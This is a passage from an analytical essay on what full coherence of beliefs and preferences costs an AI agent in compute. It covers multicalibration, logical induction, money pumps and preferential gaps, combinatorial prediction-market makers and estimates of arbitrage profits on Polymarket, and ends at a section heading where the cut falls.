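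A designer can choose any set of hypotheses for the agent to consider, such as all programs of up to eight megabytes, to suit the available compute. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that no theory could tell an agent the best way to spend, say, ten hours of compute on every problem it might meet. Like logical induction, their theory only restricts what happens in the limit.

### Passing a fixed list of tests

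Machine learning has a more practical version of the same idea, in which the opponents are a fixed list of tests. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group on a list, as well as overall.

Suppose the shipping firm gives every shipment a 0.3 chance of being late, and 30% are late. A third of the shipments go through a port where half are late, and 20% of the rest are late. The firm is calibrated overall, but someone who looks at the route can buy late-shipment tickets on the port's shipments for 30 cents when they are worth 50 cents on average. If the port is on the list of groups, the firm has to correct its probabilities for those shipments.

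The standard method for achieving multicalibration repeatedly searches for a group in which a given forecast is off on average by more than some tolerance, and moves that forecast to the average result for those cases. Each repair lowers the average squared error by the share of all cases it affects times the square of the gap it closes. For the port, this is 1/3 × 0.2², or about 0.013. A forecaster that starts by giving every case a probability of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. If each repair affects at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least 0.05, it lowers that error by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 repairs.

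This limit doesn't depend on how many groups are on the list, but the computation needed to find each repair does. Checking 1,000 groups is easy. But if the list has a group for every combination of 30 features, each of which can be present, absent or ignored, it has about 206 trillion groups. A learning algorithm may find the bad groups without checking them all, but the search is then only as reliable as the algorithm.

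Outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors introduced in 2021, describes the tests more generally. A test is a program that takes a case and an outcome and guesses whether the outcome is real or was simulated using the forecaster's probability. In the shipping example, a test could check for late shipments through the bad port, which make up 17% of real cases but only 10% of simulated ones. The forecaster passes if no test on the list can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones by more than a small margin. Tests can be stronger if they also see the forecast, which gives a condition equivalent to multicalibration, and stronger again if they can query the forecaster about other cases or read its code.

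Unlike logical induction, these methods give guarantees after a finite amount of data and computation. But they check forecasts against outcomes rather than against each other, so they need outcome data. Their guarantees also hold only on average over cases like those in the data, so an opponent who can choose unusual cases may still win.

Calibration checks can catch some incoherence, though. The forecaster that always knows whether it will rain, but gives "no rain" a constant 0.5, is calibrated on both questions. If we add "days when the forecast for rain is 1" to the list of groups to check, the forecast for "no rain" fails, because it always rains on those days. An agent could use its own forecasts for related questions as groups in this way, and run as many checks as its compute allows.

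### Outspending the opponent

A logical inductor can't run in polynomial time itself. If one did, a trader would have enough time to run the inductor's whole calculation for day n and learn its prices in advance. The trader could then trade on a sentence that says its own price on day n will be below 50 cents. If the price is going to be 30 cents, the sentence is true, so the trader buys a share and gains 70 cents. If the price is going to be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the trader sells a share and gains at least 50 cents. If it waits for the prover to settle each sentence before trading on the next, it never risks more than 50 cents, and its total gain grows without limit. The smoothness rule doesn't stop the trader, because its order depends on the price it calculates, not the published one.

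A logical inductor must eventually use more compute than any trader it is protected against. A designer can reduce the compute it needs by protecting it only against faster, simpler traders, such as those that run in linear time. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result a "dumber" inductor, because it also misses the patterns that only slower traders could find.

How much cheaper compute helps an agent therefore depends on its opponents. Suppose an agent needs twice as many steps as its opponent to be safe, and 10¹⁵ steps cost $1. Protection against an opponent limited to 10¹⁵ steps costs $2. If compute becomes a thousand times cheaper, that protection costs a fifth of a cent. But an opponent that always spends $1,000 can then run a thousand times as many steps, so protection against it still costs $2,000. Human observers are close to the first kind of opponent, since people don't think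 faster when chips improve, while rival AI systems are closer to the second.

The factor of two is optimistic for the agent. Suppose an agent with 1,000 beliefs checks every group of three for conflicts, about 166 million groups. It could still give a credence of 0.32 to each of four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. These credences add up to 1.28, but the agent's check would miss the conflict because any three add up to only 0.96. An opponent has to check about 41 billion groups of four to find such conflicts, about 250 times as many, and the agent has to do the same to be safe from this opponent.

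An agent with as much compute as its opponent can still be exploited if the two search in different places. If each checks a random 10% of the groups, there is a 9% chance that the opponent finds a particular conflict and the agent misses it. With 100 conflicts, the opponent will find about nine, on average, that the agent missed. Only an agent that checks every group can be sure it has removed every conflict.

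A rival with a copy of the agent is an especially dangerous opponent. It can ask the copy millions of questions in private, find the ones on which its answers conflict the most, and offer the original only bets on those questions. If one set of questions in 100,000 produces a serious conflict, a rival that tries a million sets will find about ten. The original gets no warning, because the rival uses the copy for all the searching. The copy and the original have the same abilities, so the original can protect itself only by searching as long or by refusing the bets.

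A rival will stop searching for an agent's mistakes when the search costs more than it expects to win. An agent that only bets small amounts is therefore safe even from opponents that could easily find its mistakes, but one that manages billions of dollars has to assume that someone will pay for a long search.

Having more compute than an opponent also doesn't help if the opponent has private information. The owner of an RSA key knows its two primes because he chose them. The logical induction guarantee doesn't cover him, because it applies only to traders that are programs using the date, the market prices and what they can calculate.

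Some losses don't involve an opponent. The taxi passenger loses $150 if it happens to have reasons to be in each of the three cities in turn, even though no one planned the route. An agent that protects itself only against clever opponents could still lose money this way, but these losses are usually the easiest for it to notice and correct because they come from situations it meets often.

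## What does tolerated incoherence cost, and are there cheaper protections than full coherence?

The taxi passenger could make all its preferences coherent before it next calls a cab. Or it could keep its circular preferences and follow one rule, never to pay to return to a city it has already paid to leave. The rule stops the loop and takes almost no computation. If rules like this prevent most of the losses that incoherence causes, the tolerance loss will be small and full coherence will seldom be worth the computation it takes.

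### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

As Shah objected, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so an observer can always describe an agent as coherent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence depends on what the agent actually wants and believes. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function ranks this sequence highest, but if the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week and has a reason to change.

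Grace describes three ways this reason can have an effect. The agent may correct its own preferences, its designers or its training may correct them, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. She calls the combined effect a force towards coherence, but doesn't claim that it always produces coherence.

A common objection is that the argument leaves out the compute needed to calculate expected utility. Grace's version includes it by predicting that an AI will become coherent only up to the point where more coherence "isn't worth the cost". With that condition, the argument predicts that an agent will remove the inconsistencies whose cost ratio is below 1 and keep the rest, but not how many it will keep.

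Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure on agents to become coherent is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and most still make inconsistent choices between $1 million and a gamble on $5 million. She considers this weak evidence about AI, because computers have quickly done things that took humans that long, and because the pressure depends on how hard it is for an agent to change.

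In a comment on Grace's post, romeostevensit notes that an agent can easily block a particular money pump, which weakens the pressure to become coherent in general. Ngo raises a different problem in the same discussion by comparing expected utility to a video game character's health points, which are useful for reasoning about the game but correspond to nothing precise in a real body. We can't say how much an AI loses by having inconsistent preferences if we can't say what its preferences are.

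### Avoiding losses with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that an agent can avoid money pumps without maximizing expected utility. He calls a strategy dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Many writers on AI claim that theorems prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this:

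- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences obey four axioms. It doesn't mention losses.
- Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they restrict credences and not preferences.
- The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the axioms from the start.

One of those two axioms is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley illustrates a third possibility with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between the two would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who can't compare them may still have no preference. He calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be described as maximizing expected utility.

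A gap in an agent's preferences seems to allow a money pump. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again and lose the dollar. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent likes the egg alone less than the egg with a dollar, which it has turned down, so it keeps the album.

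He proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later step. Following the rule also takes less work than completing the agent's preferences. To complete them, the agent would have to decide how many dollars the album is worth compared with the egg, and do the same for every other pair it can't compare. The rule needs only a list of rejected options and the preferences the agent already has.

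Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on the principle that only future options should affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley replies that, whether or not this principle is true of rational agents, a forecast about AI needs the separate claim that advanced systems will ignore their past choices. They have a good reason to consider those choices, since doing so protects them.

Critics in the discussion of Thornley's essay dispute the importance of its mathematics more than the mathematics itself. One wrote that almost nobody had claimed that every advanced AI will maximize expected utility exactly, and that a very powerful AI could depart from it in some tiny way that never matters. The essay still matters for the cost ratio because it separates the benefit of avoiding losses from the resources needed to have complete preferences.

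*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) also rejects the argument from exploitation to expected utility. According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires maximizing expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an agent that maximized it. Thornley's rule is a reason to doubt the second claim. The cost ratio is a reason to doubt the first, because an AI that would have to spend $10 of compute to avoid an expected loss of $1 does better by remaining exploitable.

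### Refusing bets

An agent that never bets can't lose to a Dutch book, but it also gives up every profitable bet. As a compromise, it can demand a margin. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true, and the agent buys only at 10 cents or more below the price its credence implies and sells only at 10 cents or more above it. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation will then pay at most 50 cents for each ticket, or $1 for the pair, and it is certain to get the dollar back.

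This works whenever the agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than the margin, because every price it accepts is then at least as good for it as a coherent price. The agent doesn't need to know the coherent credences, only an upper limit on how far they are from its own, though a reliable limit may be hard to find. With a margin of 10 cents, the host with three quarrelling guests would still pay $2.40 for tickets that return at most $2. Preventing that loss would take a margin of more than 23 cents.

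An agent that is usually right loses a lot of expected profit by requiring wide margins. If a ticket is worth 60 cents and costs 52, an agent that requires a 10-cent margin refuses it and gives up 8 cents of expected profit.

Margins also protect only against deals that the agent is free to refuse. A shipping firm has to send its cargo by some route. If it chooses a port that a strike may close, it is in effect betting against the strike. If it chooses a longer route, it pays more to avoid the risk. Even doing nothing has consequences that depend on whether there is a strike.

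### Remembering past trades

Thornley's rule also helps an agent whose preferences are circular, although his proof doesn't cover this case. The taxi passenger rides from Berkeley to San Francisco for $50. It would like to pay another $50 to go on to San Jose, but the rule forbids the second ride because the passenger likes San Jose less than Berkeley, which it turned down. The passenger stays in San Francisco and loses at most $50, but it has to refuse a trade it wants.

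An agent can similarly protect its credences by keeping a record of its bets. After buying a 60-cent ticket on one of two election candidates, it would refuse to pay 60 cents for a ticket on the other, because the two together would cost more than they could pay out. This check is easy with two tickets, but with hundreds of tickets on logically connected statements, working out whether they can ever pay back their cost is the same hard problem that an exploiter faces. The agent could check only its recent bets, but the exploiter could then delay the last bet until the earlier ones were no longer checked.

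The agent must also recognize what it is being offered. If it trades away an egg and is later offered a share in a company that owns the egg, its memory helps only if it works out that this is the same egg. A record of past trades doesn't prevent a single bad trade either, so an agent that overvalues a ticket because of an inconsistency elsewhere in its beliefs may lose money the first time it buys one.

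### Committing to a plan

An agent can also choose a whole sequence of actions at the start and carry it out. The person who pays a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble, and would pay another to switch back after a successful coin flip, saves the second penny by deciding before the flip to keep the gamble. But if the flip succeeds, she has to stick to a choice she no longer likes.

Planning takes little computation when few things can happen. With 20 events that may or may not occur, a full plan must cover 1,048,576 possible combinations. An agent without time to consider them all must leave some undecided, and the plan won't protect it if one of those occurs.

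Commitment can also stop an agent from responding to news. Suppose the firm has paid $30,000 to send its cargo by another route, and can cancel for a fee of $10,000. If the unions settle, cancelling may make sense. If the firm's credence in a strike falls only because someone asked the question in different words, cancelling wastes the fee, and the firm may have to book the route again. A firm that never cancels avoids this waste but also ignores the settlement. To tell the two cases apart, the firm has to find out why its credence changed, which takes some of the reasoning that the commitment was meant to save.

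### Repairing an inconsistency after it has cost something

An agent can wait to fix each inconsistency until it first causes a loss. Suppose the agent has 1,000 inconsistencies, each costs $1 to find and fix, and each has a 1% chance of ever causing a loss. Fixing them all in advance costs $1,000. If each loss is $20, waiting costs about $200 in losses and $10 in repairs. Waiting is cheaper as long as the average loss is below $99.

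This policy resembles logical induction, which allows any number of early losses as long as no trader can keep winning without limit. The policy works best against small losses that would otherwise recur, but works badly when the first loss is very large, because a repair can't recover the money. A rival could cause such a loss by searching a copy of the agent for its worst mistake and then exploiting it just once.

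The agent also has to notice the loss and trace it to the inconsistency. This is easy if someone sells it two tickets that can't both pay, and much harder if the loss looks like bad luck.

### Plans that undo each other

Some of the least visible losses from incoherence happen without an opponent exploiting it. Grace describes two people who take turns driving and want to go to different places. They use as much fuel as anyone else but don't get far. She also describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, so it spends one week trying to expand into textiles and the next trying to cut everything outside its main business.

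Suppose an AI spends 60% of its effort expanding a business and 40% shrinking it, and the two kinds of work cancel out. The business grows only a fifth as fast as it would if all the effort went into expansion. The AI loses 80% of the value of its work, even though nobody has offered it a bad deal. Refusing bets wouldn't help. A memory of rejected options would help only if the AI recognized that this week's work reverses last week's.

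A fixed plan works better here. If the AI chose expansion and kept to it, the waste would stop. Even an arbitrary choice between two goals it valued equally would be an improvement. But keeping to a plan is already a step towards coherent preferences. Coherence in a few large goals may therefore matter much more than coherence in thousands of small prices, and it takes far fewer comparisons.

An AI and its owner can also waste money together even when each is consistent alone. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and an AI that buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The pair would have done better if the AI had asked how much the owner would pay, and asking takes very little compute.

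### Pricing related bets coherently

Prediction markets, where people trade tickets on future events, make some of these costs measurable. Many use a market maker, a program that offers a price on every ticket. It can price each statement separately, which takes little computation but leaves inconsistencies, or it can keep all its prices consistent. Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule, which Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric also uses, keeps them consistent. It gives each possible outcome a weight, and a ticket's price is the share of the total weight on outcomes in which the ticket pays.

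Suppose a market on a three-horse race gives each of the six finishing orders a weight of 1 and sets the price of an outcome to its share of the total weight. A trader buys enough tickets on horse A winning to double the weight of the two orders in which it wins, so the total weight rises from 6 to 8. The price of A winning rises from 1/3 to 4/8, and the price of B winning falls to 2/8. The price of B coming second rises to 3/8, although nobody has bet on B. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008), a bet on a horse to win at an ordinary racetrack doesn't directly change its odds of finishing in the top two.

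Three horses are easy, but 20 horses can finish in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Chen and colleagues proved that calculating the logarithmic rule's prices is #P-hard even if traders can bet only on a particular horse finishing in a particular position. Their proof uses a counting problem already known to be #P-hard. Given a list of the positions allowed for each horse, the task is to count the finishing orders that put every horse in an allowed position. It works as follows:

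1. Choose a number N larger than the total number of finishing orders.
2. Sell enough tickets to multiply an order's weight by N + 1 for each horse in an allowed position, and by N for each horse in a forbidden one.
3. Use the market's prices, and those of similar markets with fewer and fewer horses, to calculate the total weight of all the orders.
4. Divide the total by N. Orders with a forbidden position are multiples of N and leave no remainder, while each fully allowed order leaves a remainder of 1. The remainder of the total is therefore the number of allowed orders.

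For bets of this kind, prices are coherent if they add up to 1 for each horse and for each position, as with the workers and jobs earlier. The hard part is finding the particular coherent prices that reflect every past bet as the rule requires, not coherence itself. Chen and colleagues offer a faster approximate method for these markets that still limits how much the market maker can lose.

Coherence also doesn't have to cost more money. Hanson showed that the most a market maker can lose on all combinations of n yes-or-no events is no greater than on n separate markets. With 50 states and a typical scale of $100, the maximum loss is about $3,466 either way, but the coherent market has to track about 10¹⁵ outcomes, so the difference between the two is almost entirely compute.

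*A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) describes a compromise, a market maker that passes some information between related bets and leaves the rest of the inconsistencies in place. It uses constraint generation, which starts with a few constraints, looks for others that the current answer breaks, and adds them. The design was good enough to be the basis of a real market, described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, that let people make any of millions of predictions about the 2012 elections.

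In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016), Kroer, Dudík and colleagues tried to remove the remaining inconsistencies too. They accepted that the problem is hard in the worst case but suspected that typical cases would be easier. Their method moves the prices to the nearest coherent ones, using a solver to find suitable outcomes. They tested it on bets on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, a 64-team knockout with 63 games and so about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible outcomes, and reported that it was feasible and more accurate. This supports the view that a good solver can make coherence practical where the problem has a regular structure, as a tournament does.

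### What arbitrageurs earned on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large prediction market, has no market maker that keeps its prices consistent. Traders post orders for YES and NO tickets, so inconsistencies last until someone profits from them. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated how much people earned this way in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They went through 86 million orders, grouped the trades each user made close together in time, and looked for sets of tickets that guaranteed a profit.

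| Where the inconsistency was | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO tickets on one statement | $10.6 million |
| Several exclusive statements in one market | $29.0 million |
| Statements in two related markets | $95,000 |

The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions. Traders exchanged over $3.7 billion around the 2024 US elections alone, so the total of about $39.6 million is roughly 1% of trading or less.

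Profits between related markets were tiny, perhaps because inconsistencies between markets are harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for logical links among the 46,360 possible pairs of 305 markets on the US elections. The model marked 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers confirmed 13 by hand. They found signs that traders had profited from five. One of the five paired a market on who would win the popular vote with a market on whether that winner would also become president.

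Suppose each comparison of two markets costs 1 cent and each check by hand costs $5. Searching pairs would then cost about $2,300, or 2.5% of the $95,000. Comparing every group of three markets would take 4.7 million comparisons and cost about $47,000, and comparing every group of four would cost about $3.5 million. Checking pairs is easily worth the cost here, but checking groups of four would be worthwhile only if they contained far larger mistakes. Even checking pairs isn't always worthwhile, since the researchers found no suitable pair among the 2,267 they checked outside the main election group.

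The main figures may be far too high. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted a profit only when they could identify how a trader had locked it in. The trader had to buy a complete set of tickets within ten minutes, or buy tickets and convert them within about ten seconds using a Polymarket tool. For the same year they found $291,424 in profits, less than 1% of the earlier total. They left out profits from YES and NO tickets on a single statement, because Polymarket treats these as two views of the same orders.

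The looser method may count people who bought YES, then changed their minds and bought NO at a good price. The stricter method misses anyone who assembled a set slowly. The true figure is probably between their estimates.

Gebele and colleagues also found that an inconsistency can be visible without being profitable. Polymarket has a tool that quickly turns sets of NO tickets into cash and YES tickets, but no tool does the reverse. Their order data from April and May 2026 contained 2,098 episodes of mispricing that traders would have needed the missing tool to exploit, and only 36 that they could exploit with the existing one. More than half of the episodes whose length they studied lasted at least 50 minutes.

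Traders may leave such money alone because they would have to wait for it. Suppose a complete set of YES tickets costs 97 cents and will pay $1 in eight months. At 5% interest a year, the 97 cents would earn 3.2 cents elsewhere, which is more than the 3-cent profit. An agent could also protect itself with little computation by taking payment at once and paying out only when an event is settled. Small inconsistencies would then attract few exploiters, although the delay would also discourage honest customers.

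Polymarket is an imperfect model of a single agent. Its prices come from thousands of people, each of whom may be perfectly coherent, and the losses fall on whoever posted the mispriced orders. Arbitrageurs correct the prices as they trade, so their profits are partly a payment for maintaining the prices and don't show how much the market would lose if nobody corrected them. An AI that kept its credences secret would be harder to exploit than a market that publishes its prices, but one that placed large orders without monitoring them could lose much more. The figures also cover only losses to other traders. Polymarket doesn't deliver cargo, so its records don't show the waste from two plans that undo each other.

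## Does a richer model of the world put full coherence further out of reach?

As an AI becomes more capable, it learns new facts and skills and can act in more ways. Each addition may bear on many things the AI already believes, so more of its beliefs can conflict. If the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the compute available for finding them, the AI will move further from full coherence as it improves.

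The number of statements an agent could have credences in grows much faster than the number of basic statements. Three basic statements allow eight worlds. A more complicated statement, such as "there is a strike or the cargo is late", is true in some of these worlds and false in the rest, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different statements. If the agent is coherent, the probabilities of the eight worlds determine all 256 credences. Those probabilities add up to 1, so seven of them are enough. Each new basic statement doubles the number of worlds but squares the number of statements. With five basic statements, 31 probabilities must determine credences in about 4.3 billion statements. An agent that formed each credence separately would almost certainly be incoherent.

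Sohl-Dickstein supported his parallel argument about goals by pointing out that people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet often sabotage themselves and change their minds about what they want. He allowed that the pattern might break at some level of intelligence, if an agent became able to examine and correct its own behaviour.

### How rare are systems with one goal?

Hägele and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. A dynamical system is anything whose current state governs what it does next, such as a planet in orbit or a language model adding words to a text. Some are optimizers of a fixed loss, meaning they always move towards states that score better on one unchanging measure. Hägele and colleagues write that these optimizers are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so the chance of picking one at random is zero. A model with broader abilities has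 more possible states and actions, which they think makes it even harder to turn into an optimizer. In a blog post about the work, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary.

A rule for the taxi passenger specifies, for each of the three cities, whether to stay or which city to go to next, so there are 27 possible rules. A passenger following a rule pursues a single goal if the cities can be ranked so that every ride leads to a higher-ranked one, until the passenger reaches its favourite city and stays there. Nine of the 27 rules meet this condition, and the circular route is one of the other 18. With n possible states, the share of rules that meet it is 1 in n, by Cayley's formula for counting trees. If ten yes-or-no features describe the passenger's situation, there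 are 1,024 states, and one rule in 1,024 meets the condition. With thirty features, about one in a billion does.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers the argument by quoting the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, but language models do both because training pushes them in a chosen direction instead of picking a system at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to create. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of whatever their training rewarded, and asks what their remaining failures will look like. Hägele and colleagues say they haven't tested the mechanism.

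The number of constraints also makes coherence look harder than it is. A system with thirty yes-or-no features could give each feature a weight and change a feature whenever that raised its total score. Those thirty weights would satisfy about a billion constraints. So whether the goal has a short description that training can find matters more than how rare optimizers are. A system that learned thousands of separate habits may not have such a goal.

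### Learning more or checking more

Another form of the argument is that an agent has limited compute, and whatever it uses to examine and correct itself it can't use to learn about the world. People face a similar choice. Taking courses and making useful friends tend to make someone more capable, while taking a long holiday to work out what they really want might make them more consistent. Some people spend years on this kind of self-examination and achieve little else.

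Suppose it costs an agent 1 cent to learn a fact and a hundredth of a cent to check that fact against one it already knows. Once the agent knows 100 facts, checking a new one against all of them costs as much as learning it. Once it knows 10,000, the check costs a dollar. For $1.01, the agent can then either learn one fact and check it against everything it knows, or learn 101 facts and check none of them.

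Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, proved a related result about agents that try to behave in increasingly complex ways while remaining predictable from their past experience. An agent's capacity limits how well it can do this, and it has to divide that capacity between complexity and predictability. Predictability isn't the same as coherence, but a more varied agent similarly has to use some of its capacity to keep its behaviour orderly.

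Learning and checking compete, but checking can also help with learning. When the shipping firm finds that its credences in a strike, in late cargo given a strike, and in a strike and late cargo together are inconsistent, it knows that at least one of them is wrong. Looking for the wrong one may teach it something about ports.

### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind can hold all of that game along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold even one complete and accurate description of it.

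Ordinary Bayesian reasoning works for Alexei, who starts with every possible game and rules out those that don't match what he sees. Emmy may rule out every description she has, because all of them are wrong somewhere. Suppose she has two models of a port, one in which the ferry always arrives at noon and one in which it always arrives at one o'clock. If it arrives at ten past twelve, that arrival has probability 0 under both models, and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. She needs a third model, and her earlier credences don't determine how much she should believe it. She could have set aside some probability for "something else", but she can't use that to predict the ferry until she works out what the something else is. An opponent who had already thought of the third model could trade with her both before and after she thinks of it, like the trader who knew the lemma.

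Making an agent larger doesn't solve the problem. Lewandowski and colleagues treat an agent as a pattern inside a world that works like a computer. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white squares where each square's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Any program can run as a pattern on this grid, and the grid always has more room than the pattern. However large the agent is, it can't settle on a final answer, and it does worse if it ever stops learning.

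The world may also contain other AIs. Two AIs of the same size can't each hold a full copy of the other and still have room for anything else. If both double in size, each still has to rely on a simplified model of the other. So an AI doesn't get closer to a complete model of its surroundings if its rivals grow as fast as it does.

Emmy's world also contains Emmy, which causes a stranger difficulty. Suppose an agent wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its credence in taking the $10 is 0. Its conditional credence about what it would get if it took the $10 is then zero divided by zero, so the probability axioms allow any value. The agent can believe that it would get nothing by taking the $10, take the $5 and never find out that it was wrong. Nobody can make a Dutch book against it, because any bet on what happens if it takes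 the $10 is refunded when it takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that reaches this position through valid reasoning. It searches for proofs about what it would get for each choice, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. Otherwise it takes the $10. One statement it could try to prove is "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

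1. If this sentence has a proof, a long enough search will find it, and the program will take the $5.
2. That makes the sentence true. The first half is obviously true, and logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false.
3. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee that it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that any sentence for which we can prove this has a proof.
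4. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

A program with little time would miss the proof and take the $10. Extra compute makes this program's choice worse, and more coherence checking wouldn't catch the mistake, because it isn't a failure of coherence. The program is artificial, and a designer who knows about the problem can avoid this version of it. But Demski and Garrabrant think the general question of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take is unsolved.

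### Do new facts bear on all the old ones?

The argument from growth is strongest if each new belief interacts with a large share of the old ones, but most beliefs probably don't. The opening hours of a café in Lisbon give the shipping firm no information about a strike in Hamburg. If each fact bears directly on about 20 others, then 10,000 facts have 100,000 links between them, compared with almost 50 million possible pairs. Checking a new fact against its 20 neighbours would cost a fifth of a cent at the prices above, whether the agent knew 10,000 facts or a billion.

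The agent has to know which 20 facts to check. Inference can also be hard when there are few links, because links can form loops. Suppose a delivery AI divides a city into a square grid of districts, and traffic in each district directly affects only the districts next to it. On a 20 by 20 grid, exact inference takes less than a thousandth of a second at a trillion steps per second. On a 60 by 60 grid, each district still has at most four neighbours, but the treewidth is 60 and exact inference takes about 263 years.

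Planning further ahead also makes more beliefs relevant. In the Game of Life, the colour of a square depends on nine squares one step earlier, 25 squares two steps earlier and 441 squares ten steps earlier. When influence fades with distance, an AI can ignore most of what is far away. For example, a traffic jam on the far side of the city may delay a delivery by only a few seconds. But an AI that makes long plans in a closely connected system, such as a power grid or a financial market, may not be able to ignore distant events, and people are likely to give this kind of work to the most capable AI.

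### One model or several

An agent can avoid most of the checking by storing the seven numbers instead of the 256 credences and calculating each credence when it needs it. Bayesian networks, shared samples and probabilistic circuits all work like this. The number of questions the agent could answer still grows enormously, but it does no computing for a question until someone asks it.

As an agent's picture of the world gets richer, it becomes harder to keep to one model. Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem how an agent should combine models that describe the same world at different levels of detail. Suppose the shipping firm has a detailed model of cranes, crews and weather, which gives a probability of 0.01 that a port will close tomorrow. It also has a crude model based on past closures, which gives 0.03. Someone who knows when the firm uses each model can buy a ticket from it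 that pays $1 if the port closes for 1 cent, then sell it back for 3. The firm could use only the detailed model, but it would then be ignoring evidence that the detailed model has left something out.

A language model computes the probability of the next word in a particular text, and two questions about the same event are two different texts, so its single set of weights may not amount to a single model of the world. In the discussion of *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a blog post by DragonGod, one commenter says that models trained on prediction are still fairly coherent, because what they do in one context doesn't undermine what they do in another. That may be true of much of their behaviour, but it isn't true of their credences, as Li and colleagues found when they tested Qwen3.8-27B.

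An agent can also save effort by checking only the beliefs that a decision depends on. A decision that involves 12 statements has 4,096 worlds, so a thousand such decisions have about four million, which a computer can check almost instantly. But checking each decision separately doesn't ensure that the beliefs behind different decisions are consistent. The firm might have a credence of 0.6 in a strike when it plans its routes and 0.3 when it negotiates contracts. It could then pay to reroute its cargo around the port on Monday and sign a contract on Tuesday that makes sense only if the port stays open.

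DragonGod doubts that intelligent systems will ever go much further than this. The post defines strong coherence as having goals that never change, or roughly as maximizing one fixed utility function, and suggests that this is an unnatural form for an intelligent system in a complicated world. People and animals have many values, each of which influences their decisions only in some situations. A commenter replies that agents like this will still resolve the conflicts they notice between things they currently care about, but won't adopt a single utility function for everything, because their existing values would oppose the changes that requires. If so, agents would become more coherent only in the areas where their decisions needed it.

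### Do tasks demand coherence?

Some people who expect AI to become coherent reply that the argument from growth is about minds, when the need for coherence comes from tasks. A complicated task takes many actions that all serve the same end, so any process that completes it has to be coherent to that extent, even if the system behind it is untidy. Several commenters on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* make a similar point, and note that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out longer and longer tasks.

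Longer tasks demand more coherence. Suppose an AI fails a task if even one step contradicts its plan. To complete half of its 10-step tasks, it can go wrong on at most about 6.7% of steps. For 1,000-step tasks, that limit falls to about 0.07%. An AI that notices and corrects its mistakes can make more of them and still succeed, but it needs some way to compare each step with the plan.

This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to be coherent within a task, but a weaker reason to expect coherence across tasks. One copy of a model could negotiate low freight rates for a company that ships goods while another negotiated high rates for a carrier. Each copy would pursue its goal consistently, but the two would not share a goal. Nobody loses by this, because the copies have different clients.

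If two copies of an AI worked against each other within the same firm, their efforts would cancel out. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and creates a second agent whose only goal is to make money. The second agent may propose plans that make more money but destroy the world. An AI that divides larger projects among many agents has to keep those agents consistent with one another, so the difficulty of staying coherent while growing also applies to the project as a whole.

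### When does the harm grow?

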